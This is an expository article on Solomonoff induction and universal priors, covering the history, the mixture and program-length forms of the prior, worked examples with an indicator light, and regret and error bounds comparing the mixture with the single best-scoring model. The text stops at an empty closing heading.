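# Universal priors and Solomonoff induction as a way to rank predictive models and world-models

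## What is a universal prior, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A universal prior gives every computer program a starting weight, which halves with each added bit of program length. Solomonoff induction uses such a prior to make predictions. Every program contributes to the forecast in proportion to its starting weight and to how well it has predicted the data so far. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) devised the method around 1960 as a general theory of induction, which means drawing conclusions about the unobserved from past observations. No algorithm can carry it out exactly, but it serves as an ideal against which to compare the methods that people and machines actually use.

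A universal prior was meant to solve the problem of how much a forecaster should trust each model when several fit the past. Suppose an indicator light is either off (0) or on (1) at each step, and has so far shown 010101. The forecaster has three models that fit this sequence. In Alternate, the light alternates forever. In Switch, it alternates for six steps and then stays on. In Coin, each step is the toss of a fair coin.

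Bayes' rule gives part of the answer. The forecaster starts with a prior, the degree of trust placed in each model before seeing any data. The rule multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model assigned to the data, then divides by the total so the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the degree of trust in each model after seeing the data. Alternate and Switch both assigned the sequence 010101 a probability of 1, while Coin assigned it 1/64. The table shows the calculation for two different priors.

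| | Prior A | Posterior A | Prior B | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate (next: 0) | 33.3% | 49.6% | 90% | 98.7% |
| Switch (next: 1) | 33.3% | 49.6% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Coin (next: either) | 33.3% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Forecast that the next symbol is 0 | | 50% | | 98.8% |

The data nearly eliminate Coin under both priors but don't separate Alternate from Switch. Both fit the data perfectly, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same after the data as before. For any finite record, infinitely many models fit it perfectly but predict different next observations, and the relative weight of their predictions depends only on the prior.

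### Why the prior stays open

Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability, so it is no more open to dispute than they are, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. But the axioms only require a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with each other. They don't determine the prior, which is the set of beliefs the person starts with. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an "establishment view" among Bayesians, going back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, that this freedom can't be removed. On this view, a prior expresses the forecaster's assumptions about the world, which nobody can justify absolutely and which will work well in some circumstances and badly in others. Machine learning has a counterpart in the "no free lunch" theorems, which state roughly that all learning algorithms do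 equally well when averaged over all possible data. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this average treats patternless data as just as likely as structured data, which they think is absurd as a description of the actual world. They may well be right, but their reply still relies on an assumption about the world.

The oldest proposal for a neutral prior is the principle of indifference, usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting prior depends on what one counts as a possibility. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of drawing 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white balls, returning each ball before the next draw. One forecaster gives the same probability to every possible number of black balls drawn, from 0 to 1,000. Another gives the same probability to each of the 2<sup>1000</sup>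 possible sequences. Roughly 10<sup>300</sup> sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none, so the second forecaster is nearly certain before the first draw that the count will be close to 500.

The two forecasters also learn differently. After ten black balls in a row, the first, who treats all orderings of a given count as equally likely, puts the chance of another black ball at 11/12. The second still puts it at 1/2, and would do so even after 999 black balls, because every continuation remains equally likely. Giving every complete history the same probability therefore rules out learning from observations. An infinite list of models can't all get the same positive probability either, because the total would be infinite.

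Solomonoff's solution was to apply indifference to programs instead of histories. As the introductory post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains, the sceptic about induction in effect assumes that a history is drawn at random, whereas under Solomonoff's prior a program is drawn at random and a fixed computer turns it into a history. If coin tosses supply the program, any particular string of *n* bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a pattern that a short program can generate is far more likely than one that needs a long program. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, see this as reviving Laplace's principle by giving equal probability to all descriptions of equal length. Making this idea precise requires a standard form for the data, a way of scoring forecasts and a definition of program length.

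### Sequences, programs and description length

The standard form of the problem is sequence prediction, in which the data are written as a string of bits and the task is to predict the next bit. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that all or almost all induction problems can be put in this form. Many that look different fit after a little rearranging. To classify photographs, for example, we can list each labelled photograph followed by its label, put the unlabelled photograph at the end, and predict what comes next. Rearranging a problem this way does not make it easier, but it lets us compare methods in a single setting.

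A predictor here is a rule that takes any string of symbols seen so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. Its log loss at a step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that then appeared. If it gave each of two symbols probability 1/2, its loss is one bit whichever appears. In the light example, the forecaster with prior B loses less than 0.02 bits if the next symbol is 0, and about 6.4 bits if it is 1. A predictor that gives zero probability to something that then happens suffers an infinite loss. The probabilities a predictor gives to the symbols that appear multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, so its total log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Coin's total on 010101 is six bits, and Alternate's is zero.

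The theory's programs run on Turing machines, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any procedure that a person could follow by fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can read a coded description of any other Turing machine and imitate it, much as an ordinary computer runs whatever software is loaded onto it. Infinitely many universal machines exist, and they differ in how they code their programs. The reference machine is the one a theorist chooses for measuring program length, and choosing it is in effect choosing a programming language.

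The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One is all 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, and the shortest program for it has to contain the digits themselves, which take more than 3,300 bits. (The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" does not describe it, because the phrase fits a vast number of others.) Someone could design a language in which a single keystroke prints the random number, so the choice of reference machine is a real difficulty for the theory.

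A program for Switch has to do everything that a program for Alternate does and also specify when the alternation stops and what follows, which makes it longer on most natural reference machines. If it is seven bits longer, it starts with 1/128 of Alternate's weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as the two make the same predictions. A universal prior therefore breaks the tie that Bayes' rule leaves between them, without requiring any knowledge of lights.

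### From inductive logic to neural networks

The theory has its roots in philosophy. Rudolf Carnap worked for decades on an inductive logic, a calculus for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. That degree was to depend on logic alone, so it would be the same for every reasoner. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) quotes Carnap's belief that, given some observations and a hypothesis, a mechanical procedure could in many cases work out how strongly the observations support the hypothesis, though he did not expect a machine to invent scientific theories. A successful inductive logic would have supplied the missing prior, but Carnap's programme did not succeed, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method could do everything such a logic should.

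Solomonoff studied physics at Chicago from 1946 to 1950 and attended Carnap's courses. He spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, and Gács and Vitányi record a conversation he had there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy had suggested that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff offered a counterexample, the problem of continuing a sequence given only its beginning. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that produced that beginning and then kept going would give a reasonable continuation. The discussion stopped there, but McCarthy's remark already contained most of the later theory.

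Solomonoff followed with a technical report in 1960 and a two-part paper in 1964. In the report, he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup> if its shortest binary description has *n* digits. But there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> binary strings of length *n*, so the weights for each length add up to one and the weights for all lengths add up to infinity. He corrected this flaw with an extra factor that shrank as the strings grew. In the 1964 paper, he presented four models of induction and argued informally that at least three of them were equivalent, though he acknowledged that the paper contained few rigorous results.

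The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the same measure of complexity by a different route. The usual theory of information measures a message against a set of possible messages and their probabilities. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965) questioned what this could mean for *War and Peace*, since it would require a set of possible novels with a probability for each. Kolmogorov proposed to measure the novel by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He proved that some programming methods are never worse than any other by more than a constant, and he expected reasonable methods to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which is little for a book of that size. Few people had noticed Solomonoff's work until *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*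 (Kolmogorov, 1968) named it as the first publication of the idea. Kolmogorov added that he had come to similar conclusions in 1963–64, before learning of it. Gregory Chaitin, working separately in the United States, was the third to find the definition. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff came first and needed it only as a step towards a prior.

Around 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the prior a sound mathematical definition. Levin used machines that read their input bit by bit and never change a symbol they have written, so the weights no longer add up to infinity. Solomonoff welcomed the new form but objected that the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, because a program may stop producing output (such a prior is called a semimeasure). He thought a proper forecast should add up to one and argued for rescaling it, which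 led to a long technical dispute with Levin.

Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that the universal distribution "partially" resolves the question of where a valid prior comes from. It can replace any prior that a computer could calculate and give almost the same predictions, but no computer can calculate the universal distribution itself.

Interest in Solomonoff induction has revived with large neural networks. A language model is a sequence predictor in the sense above, and its developers train it by reducing its log loss on text. Classical learning theory also does not seem to explain why such networks do so well on data they have never seen. Sterkenburg lists half a dozen papers from 2024 and 2025 that turn to Solomonoff induction for help. In one of them, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions.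 Sterkenburg doubts that the universal theory can complete the explanation. Any learning method that runs on a real computer has restrictive assumptions of its own, and in Sterkenburg's view it is more useful to identify them.

### What it means to rank models

A universal prior, combined with data, ranks all programs. The most direct reading of this ranking is as an order of plausibility, meaning how much trust each program deserves as a model given the prior and the evidence. This plausibility is the program's posterior weight, which follows from Bayes' rule once the prior is fixed.

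The most probable model may not have the best expected accuracy on new data. Suppose a forecaster considers just two models, "always 1" and "1 with probability 0.9", gives them equal priors, and then sees five 1s. "Always 1" now has a posterior of 63%, against 37% for the other model. But the forecaster still sees nearly a 4% chance that the next symbol is 0, in which case "always 1" suffers an infinite log loss. So by the forecaster's own estimates, the more probable model is much worse to rely on alone. A weighted average of the two avoids the infinite loss, which is why Solomonoff induction forecasts with a mixture of programs instead of choosing one.

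The third possible meaning is truth, or how well a model represents the process that produces the data. Rathmanner and Hutter, who care mainly about making good decisions, observe that one can predict well without identifying the correct model. Good prediction may also leave the truth undecided. For example, one program for the alternating light could flip a stored bit at each step, while another counts the steps and checks whether the count is odd. Both always make the same forecasts, so no amount of data will change their relative ranking, and the program that is shorter on the reference machine will rank higher. At most one of them matches the circuit behind the light, and it may not be the shorter one.

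## How does the prior turn program length into a ranking?

For any string *x*, Solomonoff's prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with *x* when fair coin tosses set each bit of its input tape. The reference machine is a monotone machine, the kind Levin used, so its output can only grow longer as it reads more input.

### From coin tosses to program lengths

A toy machine that can do only three things illustrates how to calculate such a probability. It is too limited to be universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

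| Input begins with | What the machine does | Chance of this input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | prints 010101… forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | copies the rest of its input to its output | 1/4 |
| 11 | prints 01 and then nothing more | 1/4 |

The output begins with 01 if the first toss gives 0 (probability 1/2) or the first two give 11 (probability 1/4). It also begins with 01 if the first four tosses give 1001 (probability 1/16), because the machine then copies the final 01. The total probability is 13/16.

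The inputs 0, 11 and 1001 are the minimal programs for 01, meaning that each makes the machine print 01 but would no longer do so without its last bit. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so no sequence of tosses can start with two of them, and we can simply add their probabilities. A particular string of *n* bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. On the reference machine, therefore,

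*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup> over all minimal programs *p* for *x*.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same formula by counting. They treat all inputs of some large fixed length as equally likely. Shorter programs get more weight because more of these inputs begin with them. For example, a 10-bit program leaves one more bit free than an 11-bit program, so twice as many inputs begin with it.

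To forecast, we calculate the probability that the symbol *a* follows *x* as *M*(*xa*)/*M*(*x*). The toy machine's output begins with 010 with probability 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32. Dividing this by *M*(01) = 13/16 gives 17/26, or about 65%, as the probability that 0 follows 01. The same calculation gives 1/26, or about 4%, for a 1.

### Programs that stop printing

These two forecasts add up to only 18/26. The missing 8/26 comes from the third row of the table, where the machine prints 01 and then nothing more. Because of such shortfalls, *M* is a semimeasure, which means that *M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1) can be less than *M*(*x*).

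Programs that stop printing can't all be thrown out because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, no algorithm can identify them all. A program that has printed nothing for an hour may print its next symbol a minute later. Sterkenburg gives another reason for keeping them. An algorithm can list all monotone machines, which allows one universal machine to imitate every other, but no algorithm can list only the machines that keep printing. No computable probability assignment dominates all the other computable ones, but once semimeasures are allowed, the class contains members that dominate all the rest. The existence of such a member was the central result of Levin's 1971 thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010).

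The shortfall never disappears completely, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. For every program that prints a string of *n* symbols, there is a longer program that runs the first one until it has printed *n* symbols and then stops. The extra length is a fixed set of instructions plus a description of *n*. After any string of *n* symbols, the missing share is therefore at least a constant times 2<sup>−*K*(*n*)</sup>, where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest such description.

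Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats it as the probability that the sequence ends at that point. Sterkenburg objects that this fits badly with the claim that any prediction problem can be coded in bits, since the possible end of the sequence could then be coded in bits too. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also considers treating the missing probability as imprecise belief, which can be divided among the possible continuations in any way. Under that interpretation, the toy machine's probability for 0 can be anywhere from 17/26 to 25/26, while the rescaling that Solomonoff favoured gives exactly 17/18.

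The dispute has little effect on the ranking of models, because a program that has stopped gives probability zero to every further symbol, so its log loss becomes infinite as soon as another symbol appears.

### The same prior as a mixture of models

The first bit or two of the toy machine's input select a behaviour, and any later bits that the machine uses serve as coin tosses for that behaviour. We can therefore calculate the probability of 01 as a weighted average over three models. Alternation has weight 1/2 and gives 01 probability 1, copying has weight 1/4 and gives 01 probability 1/4, and stopping has weight 1/4 and gives 01 probability 1. The average is again 13/16.

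Wood and colleagues show that the same split works for every universal monotone machine of the standard kind. Each working input consists of a code for some other monotone machine, followed by the input to that machine. The codes are self-delimiting, which means that no code is the beginning of another, so the universal machine can tell where the code ends. (One way to achieve this is to state the length of the code first.) If model *i* has a code of *L<sub>i</sub>* bits and gives the data probability *P<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), then

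*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2<sup>−*L<sub>i</sub>*</sup> × *P<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) over all models *i*.

This is the second form of the Solomonoff mixture. Its models are all the semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below, using rising estimates that converge on the right value. They include every computable probability distribution, because Levin proved in his thesis that some machine can generate any such distribution from fair coin tosses.

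*M* dominates every model *i* in the sum because no term is negative, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2<sup>−*L<sub>i</sub>*</sup> × *P<sub>i</sub>*(*x*). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states this property with the model's Kolmogorov complexity in place of *L<sub>i</sub>*. Most probability assignments lack it. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) compares a machine that only copies its input with one that prints zeros regardless of input. The copier gives a run of *n* zeros probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and the other machine gives it probability 1. The ratio of the first probability to the second shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the copier's probability does not stay above any fixed positive fraction of the other machine's.

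Conversely, for any positive model weights that add up to no more than one and that an algorithm can approximate from below, Wood and colleagues construct a reference machine whose *M* is exactly the resulting mixture. They break each weight into powers of one half, so a model with weight 3/8, for example, gets one code of two bits (1/4) and another of three bits (1/8). Earlier proofs had shown only that the two forms agree up to a constant factor, whereas this one shows that they define exactly the same class of priors.

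Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, noticed that the proof had not shown that the constructed machine was universal, and supplied the missing step. He also proved that the coin need not be fair. Any computable source of random bits yields the same class of priors, as long as it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. A different source needs a different reference machine to produce the same *M*. Choosing a reference machine thus amounts to choosing a set of prior weights.

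Dominance alone does not guarantee the mixture form. Wood and colleagues describe a dominant prior under which the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. Young explains that because these add up to 1, no probability is left for a machine that never prints anything, which a mixture of all models has to include.

### The ranking score

The mixture form lets us apply Bayes' rule to individual models. A model with a code of *L* bits that gives the data probability *P*(*x*) has

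posterior weight = 2<sup>−*L*</sup> × *P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

−log<sub>2</sub>(posterior weight) = *L* − log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*x*) + log<sub>2</sub> *M*(*x*).

A model's ranking score is the sum of the first two terms on the right, its program length and its log loss on the data. The last term is the same for all models, so the model with the lowest score has the highest posterior weight, and a lead of *d* bits means odds of 2<sup>*d*</sup> to 1. For example, after the toy machine has printed 01, alternation scores 1 bit, stopping 2 bits and copying 4 bits, so their posterior weights are in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1.

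Program length adds to the score once, while log loss adds to it with every symbol. A shorter program therefore starts with a fixed advantage, which a longer program can overcome by predicting better for long enough.

The score applies to one code at a time, and a model may have several. Eight codes of the same length that make the same forecasts together have as much weight as one code three bits shorter. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* notes that a model can get substantial weight from a huge number of long codes even if it has no short one.

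*M* does not determine the models' weights, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who wants to rank them. In an example from the discussion under that post, Zeros always prints 0, Ones always prints 1, and Toss flips a coin once at the start to decide which of the two to imitate. One forecaster gives each model a prior of 1/3. Another gives Zeros and Ones 1/2 each and leaves out Toss. Both assign the same probability to every sequence. But after a 0 appears, the first forecaster has a posterior of 2/3 for Zeros and 1/3 for Toss, while the second is certain of Zeros.

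Sterkenburg proves that the mixture *M* has this freedom in general, even when the list of models stays fixed. The forecasts are identical, but a ranking of models depends on the code assigned to each model as well as on *M*. One participant in the discussion considered the difference a matter of notation, which is right if only forecasts matter.

### A worked example

Suppose the indicator light from the earlier example has alternated for 16 steps, giving 0101010101010101. We compare three models, assuming the following program lengths on the reference machine (another machine could give different ones).

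- Model A alternates forever and takes 10 bits.
- Model B treats each symbol as a fair coin toss and takes 5 bits.
- Model C alternates for 16 symbols and then prints only ones. It takes 22 bits, because its program must also specify when the change happens and what follows.

A and C predict each of the first 16 symbols with certainty, so their log loss is zero. B's log loss is one bit per symbol. The table gives the ranking scores in bits.

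| Symbols seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 16 | 10 | 21 | 22 |
| 17, if the last is 0 | 10 | 22 | infinite |
| 17, if the last is 1 | infinite | 22 | 22 |

At the start, B leads A by five bits, or 32 to 1. If these were the only models, B would have 97% of the weight. A catches up after five symbols, and its advantage then doubles with each new symbol. After 16 symbols, A outweighs B by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048 to 1, and C by 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096 to 1. As with Alternate and Switch, the gap between A and C still comes only from the difference in their program lengths.

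The weights of A, B and C are now in the ratio 4,096 to 2 to 1. A gives probability 1 to symbol 17 being 0, C gives probability 1 to it being 1, and B gives each a probability of 1/2. The mixture's probability for 0 is therefore (4,096 + 1)/4,099, or 99.95%. If a 0 appears, C's weight falls to zero and A's weight grows to 4,096 times B's.

If a 1 appears instead, the mixture loses about 11 bits on that symbol and A is eliminated. B's score rises to 22 bits, the same as C's. The two now have equal weight, so the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 3/4. If symbol 18 is also a 1, C has twice B's weight, and each further 1 doubles that ratio. C can overtake B because the prior gave it a very small weight rather than zero.

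B's score after 16 symbols also shows how the two forms of *M* are related. If B's 5-bit code makes the machine copy the rest of its input, then that code followed by the 16 observed bits is a 21-bit program that prints exactly these data. The log loss of 16 bits in the mixture form equals the length of the stored data in the first form. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a program that simply contains the observations gets a low prior weight whenever the observations are complex.

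### How the ranking handles noise

Real data are rarely this regular. Suppose a fault makes symbol 17 a 1, and the light then returns to its old pattern, with a 1 at step 18, a 0 at step 19 and so on. A has already dropped out, and C drops out at step 19. B survives, but it does not use the obvious pattern.

Model F prints the symbol that fits the alternating pattern with probability 7/8 and the wrong symbol with probability 1/8. The machine reads three coin tosses for each symbol and prints the wrong one only if all three are 1. Each fault adds three bits to F's log loss, and each correct symbol adds about 0.19 bits. If F's program is 20 bits long, its score just after the fault is about 26, against 22 for B. But B's score then rises by one bit per symbol, so F has the lower score by symbol 23.

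F doesn't need to specify in advance which symbols will be wrong. It only needs to give faults a suitable probability, and its log loss includes the information about where they occur. Over a record of 800 symbols with 100 faults at random places, F's log loss is about 435 bits and its score is about 455, compared with 805 for B. A program that predicted every symbol in the record with certainty would have no log loss, but it would need to contain the positions of the faults. Listing those positions takes about 430 bits because there are so many ways to place 100 faults among 800 symbols, and the program also needs instructions for producing the pattern and reading the list. Moving the noise from the log loss into the program therefore saves little or nothing, and the list doesn't help predict faults after symbol 800.

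*M* can handle noise even though, in its first form, every program is deterministic once its input is fixed. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a mixture of certain predictions can express uncertainty. For example, someone may know that there is a cat behind one of two doors and a dog behind the other, and be 60% sure that the cat is behind the first. Each possible arrangement determines which animal is behind the first door, but a mixture that weights them 60% and 40% gives a 60% chance of a cat there. Sterkenburg describes a monotone machine with random input as a probabilistic machine that makes its own coin tosses.

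In F's case, each input that produces the 800 symbols consists of 20 bits of code followed by 2,400 coin tosses. For 700 of the symbols, seven of the eight possible results of three tosses produce the correct symbol, so there are 7<sup>700</sup> such inputs. Their probabilities add up to about 2<sup>−455</sup>, which matches F's score. So the sum over programs can give a model considerable weight even when each of its programs contributes almost nothing. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the shortest program for *x* dominates the sum, so that *M*(*x*) is roughly 2 to the power of minus that program's length. Sterkenburg cautions that this correspondence is not exact, even up to a constant factor.

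The score also determines when to stop treating something as noise. If the 100 faults fell on every eighth symbol, a program containing that rule could predict the whole record with certainty. It would rank above F if the rule added fewer than about 435 bits to F's length, and a rule that simple should take far fewer.

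## Does the highest-ranked model predict best?

A low ranking score means that a fairly short program has predicted the past well. Theorems give strong guarantees about how well the Solomonoff mixture will predict the future, but far weaker ones for the single best-scoring model.

### The regret bound

The guarantees for the mixture all start from dominance, which follows from the mixture form of *M*:

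*M*(*x*) ≥ *w* × *P*(*x*)

for every string *x* and every member *P* with prior weight *w*. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

log loss of *M* ≤ log loss of *P* + log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*).

The mixture's regret against any member is therefore at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) bits, which is *L* bits for a member with a code of *L* bits. As Sterkenburg points out, this limit does not depend on the sequence's length. It also holds on every sequence, whatever produced it.

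For example, suppose a mixture contains only models A and B from the worked example, with codes of 10 and 5 bits. A then has 1/33 of the prior weight. If the light alternates forever, A loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most log<sub>2</sub> 33, or about 5.04 bits, in total. It loses about four bits on the first five symbols and less than 0.05 bits after the tenth. The bound is also useful when no model in the mixture is perfect. If a 1,000-bit program loses 0.3 bits per symbol over a million symbols, the mixture loses at most 0.301 bits per symbol.

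The bound also limits the number of wrong guesses if we always guess the symbol with the higher probability under the mixture. When a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that symbol is at least one bit. On a sequence that a 100-bit program predicts with certainty, we can therefore be wrong at most 100 times. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) gets the same limit for a list of deterministic models, because each wrong guess eliminates models with at least half of the remaining weight but never the correct model.

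A predictor's program length can greatly overstate its possible advantage over Solomonoff induction. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) study a form of Solomonoff induction whose programs have access to all the information the forecaster already has. They prove that its regret against any predictor is limited by how much information the predictor's code contains about the data. A million bits of irrelevant code therefore give a predictor no advantage, but one with next year's sports results written into its code can win by roughly the number of bits needed to state them.

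### Solomonoff's bound on the total error

We can say more if one of the members is the true source of the data. At each step the source has some probability for each possible next symbol, and the mixture has its own. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the differences between them have a finite total. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state the result for any mixture that includes the source:

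expected total of (source's probability − mixture's probability)<sup>2</sup> ≤ ln(1/*w*).

The sum is over both possible next symbols at each of infinitely many future steps, and *w* is the source's prior weight. If the source has a code of *L* bits, the right-hand side is *L* × ln 2, or about 0.69 × *L*. For a 100-bit source, the limit is 69.3.

Other texts give half this number because they count the error for only one of the two symbols. If the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, the mixture's errors for the two symbols are the same size. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* counts only the error for 0, so its limit for a 100-bit source is 34.7. Rathmanner and Hutter use the source's Kolmogorov complexity in place of *L*, which adds a constant that does not depend on the source.

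The theorem follows from the regret bound. When the source generates the data, the mixture's expected extra log loss at each step is never negative. Multiplied by ln 2, it is at least as large as the sum of the squared differences at that step. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) also uses this inequality to study predictors that only approximate the mixture. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.6. The squared differences add up to 0.02, and the expected extra loss is about 0.0294 bits, or 0.0204 after multiplying by ln 2. The expected extra losses over all steps add up to the expected regret, which can't exceed log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) bits.

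A finite total means large errors must be rare. Poland and Hutter show that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability is off by more than *ε* is at most ln(1/*w*)/*ε*<sup>2</sup>. For a 100-bit source, the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is at most about 6,900, and the chance of more than 693,000 such steps is below 1%.

It also follows that the mixture's probabilities converge to the source's with probability one, a property called Bayesian consistency. Sterkenburg derives it from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which also covers forecasts about the entire future. Rathmanner and Hutter apply that theorem to the question of whether seeing black ravens can confirm that all ravens are black. If the source is computable and never produces a non-black raven, the mixture's probability that all future ravens will be black converges to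 1.

### What the guarantees leave open

Consistency requires a computable source and can fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. The regret bound holds for every sequence and needs no assumption about the source, but it only compares total losses. Sterkenburg says that we can't expect the mixture's predictions to converge to the correct symbols on every sequence where some member's do. The regret bound doesn't guarantee this because a member's predictions can converge while its total loss grows without limit. For example, if a member gives the correct symbol a probability of 1 − 1/*t* at each step *t* from the second onwards, its predictions converge, but its total loss after *n* symbols is log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The bound therefore allows the mixture to lose a whole bit infinitely many times, at ever rarer steps.

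A bound on the total also doesn't show when the errors will happen. A fairly short program can make the light alternate for a billion steps and then stay on. By the billionth step the mixture gives continued alternation a probability close to 1, so it loses many bits at once when the alternation stops. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's theorem as the main justification for using his method on long sequences of low complexity. Both the length and the low complexity matter, because the squared differences at a single step can add up to as much as 2. For a 100-bit source, the limit of 69.3 therefore allows complete failure on each of the first 34 symbols.

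Rathmanner and Hutter give bounds for individual steps when the sequence is computable. At step *n*, the mixture's probability of an error is roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*n*)</sup>, up to a factor that depends on the sequence, where *K*(*n*) is again the length of the shortest description of *n*. This probability therefore does not shrink steadily. After a long run of 1s, the mixture gives a 0 more probability at step 1,000,000 than at most nearby steps, because a round number takes fewer bits to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may seem absurd but see some sense in being cautious about simple numbers, since simple regularities are common in the world.

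None of these results shows how well a particular model will predict the next symbol. A model with no loss so far may give that symbol probability zero, as models A and C did at step 17.

### Predicting with the leader alone

In practice, people usually pick one model and discard the rest. Choosing the model with the lowest ranking score is a form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Poland and Hutter say that much of machine learning approximates this method. For example, developers train a neural network with a penalty for complexity, then use only that network to predict.

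Poland and Hutter ask how well the leader predicts if we choose it again after every symbol. They allow any finite or infinite list of models that includes the true source. The leader's expected total squared error is then at most 21/*w*, whereas the mixture's is at most ln(1/*w*). For a source with a 100-bit code, these bounds are about 2.7 × 10<sup>31</sup> and 69.3. Poland and Hutter also consider a more careful method, which finds the best score for each possible continuation of the data and turns these scores into probabilities. Its bound is 1/*w* + ln(1/*w*), which is still exponential in the length of the source's code.

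The factor 1/*w* is easiest to explain when every model makes definite predictions. A leader that makes an error drops out, and the next-ranked survivor takes over. Every model that leads before the true one has at least the true model's prior weight, *w*. Since all the weights add up to no more than one, at most 1/*w* models can weigh that much, including the true one. The leader can therefore be wrong at most 1/*w* − 1 times. The mixture's limit is much lower because a wrong majority guess eliminates at least half the remaining weight, while a leader's error may eliminate only the leader.

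An example adapted from Poland and Hutter shows that this worst case can happen. A light is on at every step. One model predicts that it will always be on, and each of 1,023 others predicts that it will go off for good at a different step from 1 to 1,023. The models have almost the same prior weight, with slightly more for those in which the light goes off sooner.

| Step | Leader before this step | Leader's forecast | Mixture's probability that the light is on |
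|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off from step 1 | off | 99.9% |
| 2 | Off from step 2 | off | 99.9% |
| 512 | Off from step 512 | off | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | Off from step 1,000 | off | 96% |
| 1,023 | Off from step 1,023 | off | 50% |
| 1,024 | Always on | on | 100% |

The highest-ranked model is wrong 1,023 times in a row. The mixture gives the correct symbol the highest probability at each of the first 1,022 steps, and its total log loss is about ten bits.

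A universal prior would not weight these models almost equally, because "always on" has a short program and most switching times take many bits to specify. But when the true source needs a long program, enormously many shorter programs may rank above it, and the general proof does not rule out that they fail one at a time. Poland and Hutter leave open how often the highest-ranked model converges quickly under a universal prior. Even among coins with computable biases, they think it may converge quickly for many sources but perhaps not all.

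The highest-ranked model also has no regret bound that holds on every sequence. In another of their examples, the list contains a fair coin and a model that always predicts 0, with equal priors. The fair coin is the true source. Half the time the first symbol is 0, and "always 0" then ranks highest. It gives probability zero to a 1, so its expected log loss on the next symbol is infinite. The mixture's regret against the fair coin never exceeds one bit.

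Some of these worst cases are more serious than others. Poland and Hutter also consider a fair coin among *N* biased ones, whose probabilities of a 1 are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. All the coins have equal priors, and the fair one is the true source. The leader's total squared error is at least (*N* − 4)/84. For 10,000 biased coins, that is at least 119, while the mixture's total is at most 9.2. But most of the leader's total comes from tiny errors spread over an extremely long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. In the light example, by contrast, the leader is completely wrong at each of the first 1,023 steps. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) also shows that, for coins, mild conditions on the prior lower the leader's limit to about the mixture's.

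### A leader that keeps changing

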